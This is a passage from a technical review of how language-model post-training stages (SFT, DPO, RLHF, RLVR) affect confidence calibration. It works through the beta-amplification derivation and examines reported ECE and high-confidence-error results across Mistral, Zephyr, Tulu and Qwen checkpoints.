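The poor predictions came mostly from models that reasoned step by step, since such a model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Base models that reasoned this way were badly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. Cross-entropy training alone therefore doesn't guarantee calibration.

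### Where the guarantee stops

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that models will be well calibrated after pretraining or SFT, but only on questions that resemble the training data. A pretraining corpus is so broad that most exams plausibly resemble part of it, though the researchers expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. SFT demonstrations are much narrower, so the prediction covers far fewer tests after SFT.

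The theorem also concerns loss on the test questions, which can rise while training loss falls. The paper explains the overconfidence of many image classifiers this way. Their developers track accuracy and often keep training after test loss starts to rise, while developers of language models usually stop before then. SFT for several epochs on a small dataset may be more like training an image classifier, which would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw calibration error grow with each epoch. Overconfidence after SFT on an unseen task is therefore compatible with the theory.

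Nakkiran and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect calibration from RLHF, DPO or RLVR, although the theory does not rule it out. The lack of a guarantee does not explain why models should be overconfident rather than underconfident, so the explanation has to come from the preference objectives.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

In RLHF, training looks for the model π that maximizes

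E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the starting model, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty on it.

If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, an accurate reward model scores that response slightly higher. Without the penalty, the language model that earns the most reward would give it every time, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

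The penalty softens this result. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the solution with the penalty included:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The usual way to connect rewards with human judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

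p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

The difference between the two rewards is therefore ln(p / (1 − p)). When we put this difference into the solution and take the ratio for the two responses, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

If the starting model assigns both responses equal probability, the final odds are the odds of the judges' preference raised to the power 1/β. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The model then assigns the preferred response about 98 per cent of the two responses' combined probability, although only 60 per cent of judges chose it.

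The effect depends heavily on β. The following table gives the preferred response's share of the probability, from equal starting odds, at the three values of β that Xiao, Li and colleagues used in their experiments:

| Share of judges who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the judges' preferences exactly, provided that the starting odds were equal.

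DPO has the same optimum. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). This is also a cross-entropy, and a proper loss, but the probability it fits is the chance that a judge will prefer y_w. The model's own log odds, measured from where they started, are the log odds of that forecast divided by β. A DPO model could therefore forecast the judges' preferences with perfect calibration and still, at β = 0.1, give 98 per cent to a response that 60 per cent of them prefer.

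Some of this sharpening is intentional. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A base model that matched the frequencies in its training text might assert the misconception in half of its answers. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it that often.

The 98 per cent is better treated as an illustration than a forecast, partly because training may stop well short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues also point out in the 2024 paper that real reward models tend to overfit their training comparisons, so the reward gaps may not reflect true preference rates. In that case β may partly correct the scale of the rewards, and they expect it to cause fairly little distortion.

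If a dataset records only one judgement per pair, no judgement favours the rejected response, so the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap in log-probability between the two responses grows. Repeated SFT on one demonstration similarly keeps raising the probability of its tokens. Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even while both responses become less likely and their probability moves to text outside the dataset.

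### From chat responses to exam answers

The calculation applies to pairs of responses to a prompt, usually whole passages of text. It doesn't establish what probabilities the model will later give the answers A to D on a multiple-choice exam.

Training can greatly shift the odds between two long responses while barely changing the probability of any single token. If the two responses have 200 tokens each, raising the probability of each token in one by about 1 per cent and lowering it in the other by the same proportion shifts the odds by a factor of 58. With a one-letter answer, an equally large shift would all fall on one token. Preference judgements also depend on tone, format and helpfulness, so a model could learn strong preferences between styles of reply without becoming more confident about facts. Whether the sharpening carries over to exam answers has to be tested.

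Xiao and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on restoring calibration that it does. They use the term preference collapse for cases where a model favours the preferred response by more than people do:

π(y_w | x) / [π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x)] > P(y_w preferred to y_l).

In this account, the habit generalizes to pairs the model has never seen and then to multiple-choice questions. The model puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct, and its high-confidence wrong answers produce the calibration error.

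If the sharpening transferred fully to exam answers, the calibration errors should be very large. Suppose judges pick the correct one of two answers 60 per cent of the time, and a model adopts their choices with the amplification at β = 0.1. The model would be 98 per cent confident and 60 per cent accurate, a gap of 0.38. The largest ECE that Xiao and colleagues report for an aligned model is 0.201. Either the sharpening transfers to exam answers much more weakly, or something else produces the error.

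Kadavath and colleagues' early experiment mildly supports the mechanism. If training amplifies every preference by the same power, a single temperature should reverse the change. For instance, dividing the log odds by ten takes the 98 per cent in the example back to 60. A single temperature largely worked on their RLHF model, but on the Tulu model that Xiao and colleagues tested, it only reduced the ECE from 0.195 to 0.113, so a common amplification factor can't explain all of that model's error.

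### An older meaning of preference collapse

The term comes from the 2024 paper, which shares its first author and several others with the 2025 paper. In the 2024 paper, collapse is mainly a problem that RLHF inherits from its starting model. Suppose the SFT model favours one response by 99 to 1, while 60 per cent of judges prefer the other. By the odds formula, at β = 1, which does not amplify the judges' preferences, the odds after RLHF are 99 × (0.4 / 0.6), or 66 to 1. The model still gives a probability of over 98 per cent to the response that only 40 per cent of judges prefer.

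Xiao and colleagues found such lopsided starting points in practice. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B and compared how the starting model and the reward model split preference between the two responses in each pair. The starting model's shares were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread. The researchers weren't sure why but suspected length, because a short and a long response can easily differ in probability by a large factor.

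This evidence gives little support to the idea that preference optimization creates the problem, since the imbalance existed before preference optimization began. It is also weak evidence against SFT. If length explains the imbalance, a model can give one long response a thousand times the probability of another without being confident about any fact in either.

The 2024 paper also tests a modified penalty designed to match the reward model's preferences. With Llama 2 7B at β = 0.1, the best version reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model, measured as KL divergence, from 1.53 to 1.33. The entropy of the model's output was 0.90, almost the same as the 0.92 under the standard penalty. The model matched the preferences more closely without spreading probability more broadly over possible outputs, so collapse on preference pairs and general sharpening seem to be at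 least partly separate.

None of these experiments measured calibration on an exam. The equivalent of the label-smoothing test for SFT would be to train copies of one SFT model with several values of β and compare their ECEs on unseen questions. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 paper includes this comparison, so the link between the amplification formula and exam confidence remains an inference.

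### The models behind the 2025 claim

Xiao and colleagues tested four models that they describe as aligned with RLHF or DPO. They measured ECE on 2,000 questions drawn from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA, and again on ARC-Challenge. The labels in the paper do not always match the training the models had received:

| Model | Label in the paper | Training | ECE, mixed exam questions | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
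|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | RLHF | SFT only | 0.142 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B | DPO | SFT, DPO and probably RLVR | 0.195 | 0.121 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | SFT and DPO | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | SFT and DPO | 0.201 | 0.132 |

The clearest error concerns Vicuna. Xiao and colleagues write in the main text that its developers aligned it through RLHF, and they list it on their conference poster among the models in which they saw preference collapse. In their appendix, however, they describe it as a version of Llama 2 tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. LMSYS confirms this in its model card for *vicuna 7b v1.5*, where it calls the method supervised instruction fine-tuning and mentions no reward model or preference data.

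Vicuna's ECE of 0.142 is therefore evidence that a model can be clearly overconfident after SFT alone. It is nearly as high as the 0.156 for OLMo 2, which was trained with both SFT and DPO. Once Vicuna's label is corrected, the paper also has no example of PPO-style RLHF, so its results on preference optimization apply only to DPO.

The comparison isn't entirely unfavourable to the preference account, because the DPO models may have been considerably more confident than Vicuna. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE. Vicuna answered 43 per cent of the mixed questions correctly, so its average confidence was at most about 58 per cent. The Mistral model answered 63 per cent correctly, and its average confidence may have been as high as 83 per cent. But the DPO models were also more accurate and came from different base models, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO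 caused any difference in confidence.

A smaller problem is that the paper calls the model Tulu DPO, but its footnote links to Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, the final model after RLVR. If the experiments used the linked model, the ECE of 0.195 includes any effect of RLVR.

This matters because Tulu supplies the paper's only comparison between stages. One figure shows Tulu's ECE for the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model, and the version that Xiao and colleagues recalibrated with further fine-tuning. If the DPO point shows the linked model, the step from SFT to DPO combines two training stages. The paper's main results compare each aligned model only with recalibrated versions of itself, not with the SFT model it came from.

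Xiao and colleagues selected these four models partly because their calibration was notably poor. They passed over Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. The four ECEs therefore show how bad calibration can get in an aligned model, but they are a poor guide to what is typical.

### What happened between SFT and DPO in Zephyr

Nakkiran and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though it is a small part of a large study. They ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and a mostly competition-level set) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They included five solved examples in each prompt and asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics tests, step-by-step reasoning.

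The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. Confidence was the share of samples in the largest group, so it does not fall just because an answer is long or can be worded in several ways. They then measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids abrupt changes at bin boundaries.

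Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Base models that got more questions right were not visibly better calibrated. Calibration varied much more among the chat models. Many were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence, although on GSM8K they tended to be underconfident when they reasoned step by step.

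The abstract attributes this damage to reinforcement-learning instruction tuning and calls it systematic. The broad comparison can't support that conclusion, because chat models have normally been through SFT too. A separate plot of calibration error against accuracy covers all the models, but it groups them by whether they are base or chat models and by how they answered, so it doesn't distinguish SFT from DPO or RLVR either.

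Only one comparison that the paper discusses separates the two stages. It compares Mistral-7B-v0.1 with a version after SFT, zephyr-7b-sft-full, and a version after both SFT and DPO, zephyr-7b-dpo-full. The two tuned models follow the Zephyr recipe but are different checkpoints from the better-known zephyr-7b-beta and its predecessor. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated.

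This comparison is the most direct evidence that preference optimization is the main cause of overconfidence, because DPO was the only training between the two tuned models. It also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that preference optimization adds little once SFT is complete. But their PPO run began from a model that was already overconfident, while the Zephyr SFT model was better calibrated before DPO and so had more room to get worse. Both results could be correct for the training recipes they tested.

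One model family is still a narrow basis for a general claim about preference optimization. Zephyr's preference data came from AI judges, and the comparison did not include PPO or other values of β. SFT also did better than DPO when Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 with each method from the same starting point, but only on tasks that the training data covered.

Even the Zephyr comparison does not fully separate the effect of the DPO objective from the effect of its data. The DPO model was trained further on new prompts and responses, which could have caused some of the overconfidence under any loss. A useful control would be to train the SFT model further by the same amount on the preferred responses alone, with ordinary cross-entropy. If that model's calibration barely changed while the DPO model became overconfident, the objective would be the likely cause, but if both became equally overconfident,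 the data would be a better explanation.

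## The case that every stage adds overconfidence

SFT and preference optimization could both make models overconfident. Huang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through the Tulu 3 recipe and concluded that SFT, preference optimization and RLVR all add overconfidence. Another team's measurements of the same checkpoints support this conclusion for DPO and are consistent with it for SFT, but they show no harm from RLVR. Which stage looks worst also depends on the measure.

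### Five base models and their chat versions

The test questions ask for short facts, such as who directed a film. There are 12,509 from PopQA, which draws on Wikidata and covers many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The models always chose the most likely next token, and an answer counted as right if it matched a name or alias in Wikidata. Two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

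The table compares each base model with its chat version. The column on confident answers shows what percentage of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were right, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | High-confidence errors | Confident answers that were right | Accuracy on all questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
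| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

A calibrated model would get at least 95 per cent of its confident answers right. All five base models meet this standard, but all five chat models fall well short of it. The chat template explains only part of the gap. Huang and colleagues also tested some of the chat models without it, and those models still made at least four times as many high-confidence errors as their base models.

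Some of the paper's figures conflict. In the main results, accuracy falls after tuning in every pair, but a breakdown by dataset in the appendix shows it rising. For Mistral 7B, it rises from 28.5 to 38.2 per cent on PopQA and from 45.1 to 59.6 per cent on TriviaQA. The main results give the Mistral base model an ECE of 0.097, but the breakdown gives 0.045 on PopQA and 0.036 on TriviaQA. Pooling the two sets of answers in the same bins can't produce an ECE above the weighted average of those two values, which is 0.041. The Llama 3.1 8B base model makes 38 high-confidence errors in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in the checkpoint sequence.

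These conflicts make the exact multiples unreliable, but they don't change the direction of the result. In both versions, chat models with their official templates make at least ten times as many high-confidence errors as base models. Even if accuracy fell as the main results indicate, the drop would explain less than half the rise in ECE in every pair.

### Tulu 3, one stage at a time

To separate the effects of the stages, Huang and colleagues gave the same 22,267 questions to the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints that followed it. They reported confident right answers as percentages, so the counts in that column are approximate.

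| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share right | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,445 | 63 | 96% | 3.625 | 1.256 |
| After SFT | 2,950 | 258 | 92% | 2.818 | 1.465 |
| After DPO | 4,741 | 621 | 88% | 2.150 | 1.776 |
| After RLVR | 5,482 | 852 | 87% | 1.936 | 2.024 |

A first-token entropy of 3.625 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 38 tokens, and an entropy of 1.936 to choosing evenly among about 7. The margin is the gap between the logits of the two most likely tokens. Predictions sharpen at every stage by both measures.

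Answer length can explain little of this. Answers averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at all four checkpoints. When only the first token is in doubt, slightly longer answers reach the 0.95 threshold a little more easily, because the first token needs a probability of about 0.84 in a 3.5-token answer and 0.88 in a 2.6-token one. But the final model made more high-confidence errors than the DPO model even though its answers were slightly shorter.

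The error counts overstate the loss of calibration, because confident correct answers also became more common. From the base model to the final one, high-confidence errors increased more than thirteenfold, while the share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, from 4 to 13 per cent. But that share rose at every stage, which couldn't happen if training only made the model confident in more of its correct answers.

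### Dividing the blame

Several reasonable ways of dividing the increase among the stages give different rankings:

| Measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence errors added | 195 | 363 | 231 |
| Factor by which the stage multiplied them | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Errors added beyond what a calibrated model could make | 98 | 255 | 182 |
| Share wrong among the confident answers added | 11% | 17% | 24% |
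| Fall in first-token entropy | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

DPO added the most high-confidence errors, but SFT increased them by the largest factor. That factor is the least reliable of these measures because it is calculated from the base model's very small error count. If that count were 38, as in the main comparison, instead of 63, the factor for SFT would be 6.8 instead of 4.1.

The third row adjusts for the growth in confident right answers. The DPO model gave 5,362 answers a confidence of at least 0.95. A calibrated model would get at most 5 per cent of these wrong, or 268, but the DPO model got 621 wrong, an excess of 353. By the same calculation, the excess was 98 after SFT and 535 after RLVR, and the base model had none. On this measure DPO still adds the most (255), followed by RLVR (182) and SFT (98).

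RLVR looks worst if we count only the answers that each stage added to the confident group. SFT added about 1,700 answers, of which 11 per cent were wrong, while RLVR added about 970, of which 24 per cent were wrong. These are net figures, since some answers may also have dropped below the threshold.

A fixed threshold also understates the earlier stage's contribution to overconfidence. If SFT raises the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.60 to 0.94 and DPO then raises it to 0.96, the count attributes the whole error to DPO, although SFT caused nearly all of the increase. ECE would reflect both changes, but Huang and colleagues report neither ECE nor overall accuracy for the separate stages.

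### Calibration error for the same checkpoints

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report ECE for the three tuned models in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, as part of a test of a recalibration method. They read confidence from the answer letters on MedMCQA's medical exam questions. ECE was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR.

DPO therefore raised the calibration error by about 0.10, while RLVR left it almost unchanged. The values varied by only about 0.01 between random splits of the data, so the increase from SFT to DPO is far too large to be noise. This is strong evidence that preference optimization adds substantial calibration error after SFT, at least for the Tulu recipe. Because the ECE is almost the same after DPO and RLVR, it matters less whether Xiao and colleagues tested the DPO model or the final one.

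SFT's contribution is harder to determine, because Luo and colleagues don't give an ECE for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, though they do give 0.095 for its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. If the newer base model had a similar ECE, SFT added about 0.05, half as much as DPO. For SFT to have added as much as DPO, the base model's ECE would have to be about 0.046. That is possible, since another base model in their study, Gemma 3 12B, had an ECE of 0.044.

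The results for RLVR conflict more clearly. RLVR increased high-confidence errors by more than a third on factual recall but had no visible effect on the medical exam. The tasks (recalling a name and choosing a letter) and the confidence measures both differ, so neither result disproves the other. The evidence of added overconfidence is therefore stronger for SFT and DPO than for RLVR.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make confidence less informative in other models. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO moved the average probabilities of right and wrong responses closer together. They moved closer still when the researchers left out the tokens of responses that had scored below average. The paper describes this as miscalibration, but a narrower gap more directly indicates weaker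 discrimination. The starting model was already a chat model, so the experiment doesn't measure what RLVR adds in the Tulu sequence.

### Why Zephyr's SFT model made only 13 confident errors

The Mistral-to-Zephyr sequence appears to contradict the claim that every stage adds overconfidence. Huang and colleagues counted 186 high-confidence errors for the base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. If these counts are taken at face value, SFT reduced high-confidence errors by 93% and DPO then increased them about fiftyfold.

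| Checkpoint | Average tokens (right / wrong answers) | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were right | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 3.0 / 3.2 | 186 | 94% | 3.148 |
| mistral-7b-sft-beta | 9.6 / 12.5 | 13 | 86% | 1.981 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 29.3 / 40.9 | 655 | 83% | 0.698 |

Most of the drop to 13 occurred because the base model gave a bare name, while the SFT model tended to write a sentence. Suppose the SFT model names the wrong director in a twelve-token sentence, with a probability of 0.99 for nine of the tokens and 0.75 for three ordinary words that have good substitutes. The geometric mean is 0.92, so the error doesn't count as confident. The same wrong name on its own, at 0.99 per token, would count. Confident right answers fell for the same reason, from about 2,900 to about 80.

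Huang and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.80, which allows more variation in wording. At that threshold, the SFT model made 1,473 errors and the base model made 1,341. SFT no longer appears beneficial, but the 10 per cent increase is weak evidence of harm because the two models' answers differ so much in length. The share of confident answers that were right also fell after SFT, from 94 to 86 per cent, though the 86 per cent figure is based on only about 93 answers.

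The jump after DPO has the opposite problem, because averaging over a very long answer can hide doubt about the fact itself. If the first token of the name in a forty-token answer had a probability of only 0.2 and the other 39 tokens each had 0.99, the geometric mean would still be 0.951. DPO may therefore have produced some of the 655 errors by raising the probabilities of the model's phrasing. Doubling the limit on answer length from 32 to 64 tokens barely changed the share of high-confidence errors, from 2.99 to 3.10 per cent, so cutting answers short didn't cause the increase. However, this test doesn't remove the effect of averaging over many tokens.

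First-token entropy avoids the averaging, and Huang and colleagues treat it as a measure of the decision about the answer. That works when the answer is a bare name, as in the Tulu sequence. But the first token of a full sentence is often a word such as "The", so the fall to 0.698 may partly reflect a standard opening that Zephyr has learned. The margin also did not rise at every stage. It fell slightly after SFT, from 1.586 to 1.466, before rising to 3.847 after DPO.

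Nakkiran and colleagues found that DPO worsened calibration in similar Zephyr checkpoints, and this is better evidence because answer length has little effect on their measure. So the evidence that DPO adds overconfidence in Zephyr is fairly good, while the evidence that SFT does depends on small differences.

### Do the models' answers become less varied?

If training sharpens a model, repeated samples should also become more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested this on both sequences by drawing ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouping answers with similar wording.

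Along the Mistral-to-Zephyr sequence, SFT and DPO reduced the average number of groups per question by about the same amount, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause because the share of questions with only one group rose from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent at that stage, but that is a change from three questions to eight. Liu's measurements of token-level entropy support the conclusion more clearly, since entropy fell by 0.120 after SFT and by 0.279 after DPO.

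In the Tulu sequence, by contrast, the average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 in the final model, after DPO and RLVR. That final model also had the lowest first-token entropy in Huang and colleagues' experiment. It may be more confident when giving a short name but still vary the wording of longer replies. Liu's grouping depends on wording and did not measure calibration, so these results don't contradict the increase in high-confidence errors. They do show that training can make a model more confident in its answers without making its text less varied.

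Published stage-by-stage results for the OLMo models are scarcer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B only after preference training, so its results can't separate the effects of DPO and SFT.

### Where confidence appears inside the network

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network wrong answers become confident. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral 7B. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's output, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if processing stopped there.

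In Mistral 7B, the margin between the two leading tokens stayed close to zero through about the first 26 layers, then rose above 4 in the last few. The chat model settled on its final token at layer 28.4 on average for confident wrong answers and at layer 27.3 for confident right ones. For the base model, the averages were 27.9 and 27.2.

This pattern is weak evidence about the effect of training. The researchers chose only answers that ended with a confidence of at least 0.95, so a large margin in the last layer was almost guaranteed. The late rise also looks much the same for right and wrong answers, and for base and chat models. Training did change how many wrong answers showed the rise, but the analysis includes no checkpoint between the base and chat models, so it can't show which stage caused that change.

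At layer 16, halfway through the network, the chat model's entropy was already far lower than the base model's. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that overconfidence emerges only in late layers. Tuning may narrow the set of candidate answers by that point.

Even so, the network keeps some information about which answers are right. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers (probes) to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones using the model's activations. At layer 31, the AUROC was 0.809 before DPO and 0.804 after ten epochs. Post-training even seems to help in OLMo 3, where *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares the base, SFT, DPO and final models and reports that post-training reduced a truth probe's errors. Better internal information doesn't guarantee better calibrated answers, but it makes a simple loss of knowledge a less likely cause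 of overconfidence.

### Capping the DPO margin

The most direct causal evidence in the paper concerns DPO. Ordinary DPO sets no limit on the gap between the two responses in a pair, so Huang and colleagues added a ceiling:

loss = −ln σ( min(βΔ, M) ), with M = M₀ · exp(−γ · H / ln |V|).

Here Δ is how much training has widened the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, H is the starting model's first-token entropy, |V| is the vocabulary size, and M₀ and γ are settings. Once βΔ reaches M, the loss for that pair stops changing, so the pair has no further effect on the model.

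The ceiling is lower for prompts where the starting model was unsure, but the adjustment is small. With M₀ = 3.8, γ = 1 and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, an entropy of 1 lowers the ceiling only from 3.80 to 3.45. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 high-confidence errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and the entropy-dependent versions produced between 138 and 143. The benefit therefore seems to come from having a ceiling rather than from varying it with entropy.

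In the main experiment, the team trained copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct with and without the ceiling for ten epochs:

| Epoch | Errors, DPO | Errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped | ECE, DPO | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 45.8% | 47.5% | 0.354 | 0.298 |
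| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

After eight epochs, the capped model made 35.3 per cent fewer high-confidence errors than the model trained with ordinary DPO. Both models started from the same point and trained on the same pairs, so the uncapped margin must have caused the difference. Some of the difference arose because ordinary DPO also made the model wrong more often. But among wrong answers, 19 per cent had a confidence of at least 0.95 with ordinary DPO, compared with 13 per cent with the cap.

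Average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from about 76 per cent after the first epoch to 84 per cent after the tenth, with or without the ceiling on the margin. The capped model ended with a lower ECE only because it was more accurate. The ceiling kept many wrong answers out of the most extreme confidence range, but something else in the extra training still made the model more confident.

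The experiment also resembles ordinary preference training only in its first epoch, when the ceiling made a difference of just 2.4 per cent. It used 3,000 preference pairs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. According to Liu, Zephyr's DPO stage made one pass through 60,000 pairs at a tenth of that rate. Before this DPO, the starting model had been through its developer's full instruction tuning and made 1,615 high-confidence errors. The paper sometimes calls it the base model, but the real Mistral base model made 97. One epoch of DPO therefore added almost nothing to a model that was already very overconfident, much as Zhu and colleagues found with PPO.

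Runs that start from less overconfident models are more relevant to the order of stages. In a shorter run that the paper describes as starting from the Tulu 3 SFT model, high-confidence errors rose from 102 to 132 between the first and second epochs of ordinary DPO, but only from 91 to 94 with the ceiling. With Qwen3 8B, ordinary DPO caused no runaway growth in the margin and the ceiling made little difference, so the effect isn't universal.

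Huang and colleagues offer a proof that a larger margin always lowers the DPO loss, but SFT on a fixed demonstration has no finite stopping point either. They argue that varied wording in SFT data limits the margin's growth, while DPO speeds it up. Yet their DPO gradient contains the same limiting term as their SFT gradient, multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the margin grows, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

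### Changing the strength of the penalty

A smaller experiment in the same paper provides the comparison missing from Xiao and colleagues' two papers: DPO from one starting model with several values of β. The amplification formula predicts more overconfidence with a smaller β. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch at each value:

| Model | High-confidence errors | Accuracy | ECE |
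|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| β = 0.20 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| β = 0.10 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |

As the formula predicts, ECE rises steadily as β falls, although the factual questions tested are quite unlike the preference data. This is the best available sign that sharpening between responses carries over to confidence in facts. But estimated average confidence rose by only about two percentage points even at β = 0.05, probably because training for one epoch on 3,000 pairs stops far short of the optimum the formula describes.

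These values are comparable only with each other, because the ECE after one epoch at β = 0.10 is 0.377 here but 0.282 in the ten-epoch experiment, although the number of high-confidence errors is 1,630 in both. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Changing the preference data had an effect of similar size. When the team replaced UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preference judgements, one epoch of DPO at β = 0.10 produced more high-confidence errors (1,718 instead of 1,630) but better calibration as measured by ECE (0.362 instead of 0.377).

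## Does the training loss protect calibration on tasks outside the training data?

Xie and colleagues argue that SFT keeps models calibrated because cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT makes base models overconfident, and the label-smoothing experiments support this finding. Both can be right if cross-entropy protects calibration on the tasks in the training data but much less on other tasks. Most of the experiments fit this explanation, but training on a task doesn't guarantee good calibration on it, and some of the benefit carries over to similar tests.

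### What the loss leaves open

Training minimizes the average cross-entropy over the training questions only. If a kind of question never appears among them, the model's confidence on it does not affect the loss and depends instead on how the network generalizes.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to always give the same probability to the option that looks best. If that option is right in 95 per cent of the training questions, a probability of 0.95 minimizes the training loss. On an unseen exam where the best-looking option is right only 70 per cent of the time, the model still assigns 0.95, so it is overconfident by 0.25. If it had trained on the harder questions and been tested on the easier ones, it would have been underconfident by 0.25, even though its training loss would also have been at its minimum.

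Real models learn far more than one rule, but ordinary instruction data resembles the easy training set because the demonstrated response always counts as correct.

The two sides disagree less on this point than their main claims suggest. Xie and colleagues say that cross-entropy gives good calibration when the training data represent the true task, but warn that confidence may be unreliable on other kinds of questions. In the multilingual study of SFT, Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to calibration to a difference in distribution between the instruction data and the exams.

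### SFT, GRPO and DPO from the same starting model

The same-start experiment by Xie and colleagues is the main empirical support for the claim that SFT calibrates. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each on questions from seven benchmarks. Four were classification tasks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), AG News (sorting articles by topic), CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag. The others were GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, one with retrieved documents and one without. These are the averages on test questions from the same seven benchmarks:

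| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly did best, but the table only partly supports the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. Both methods lowered ECE, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. Only the lower AUROC after DPO counts as a deterioration.

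Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECEs after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy rather than better confidence. Their BoolQ results support this. Average confidence was about 99.4 per cent before training and 99.7 per cent after either method, while accuracy rose from 84 per cent to 88 or 89. After SFT, average confidence was 89.1 per cent and accuracy was 89.3.

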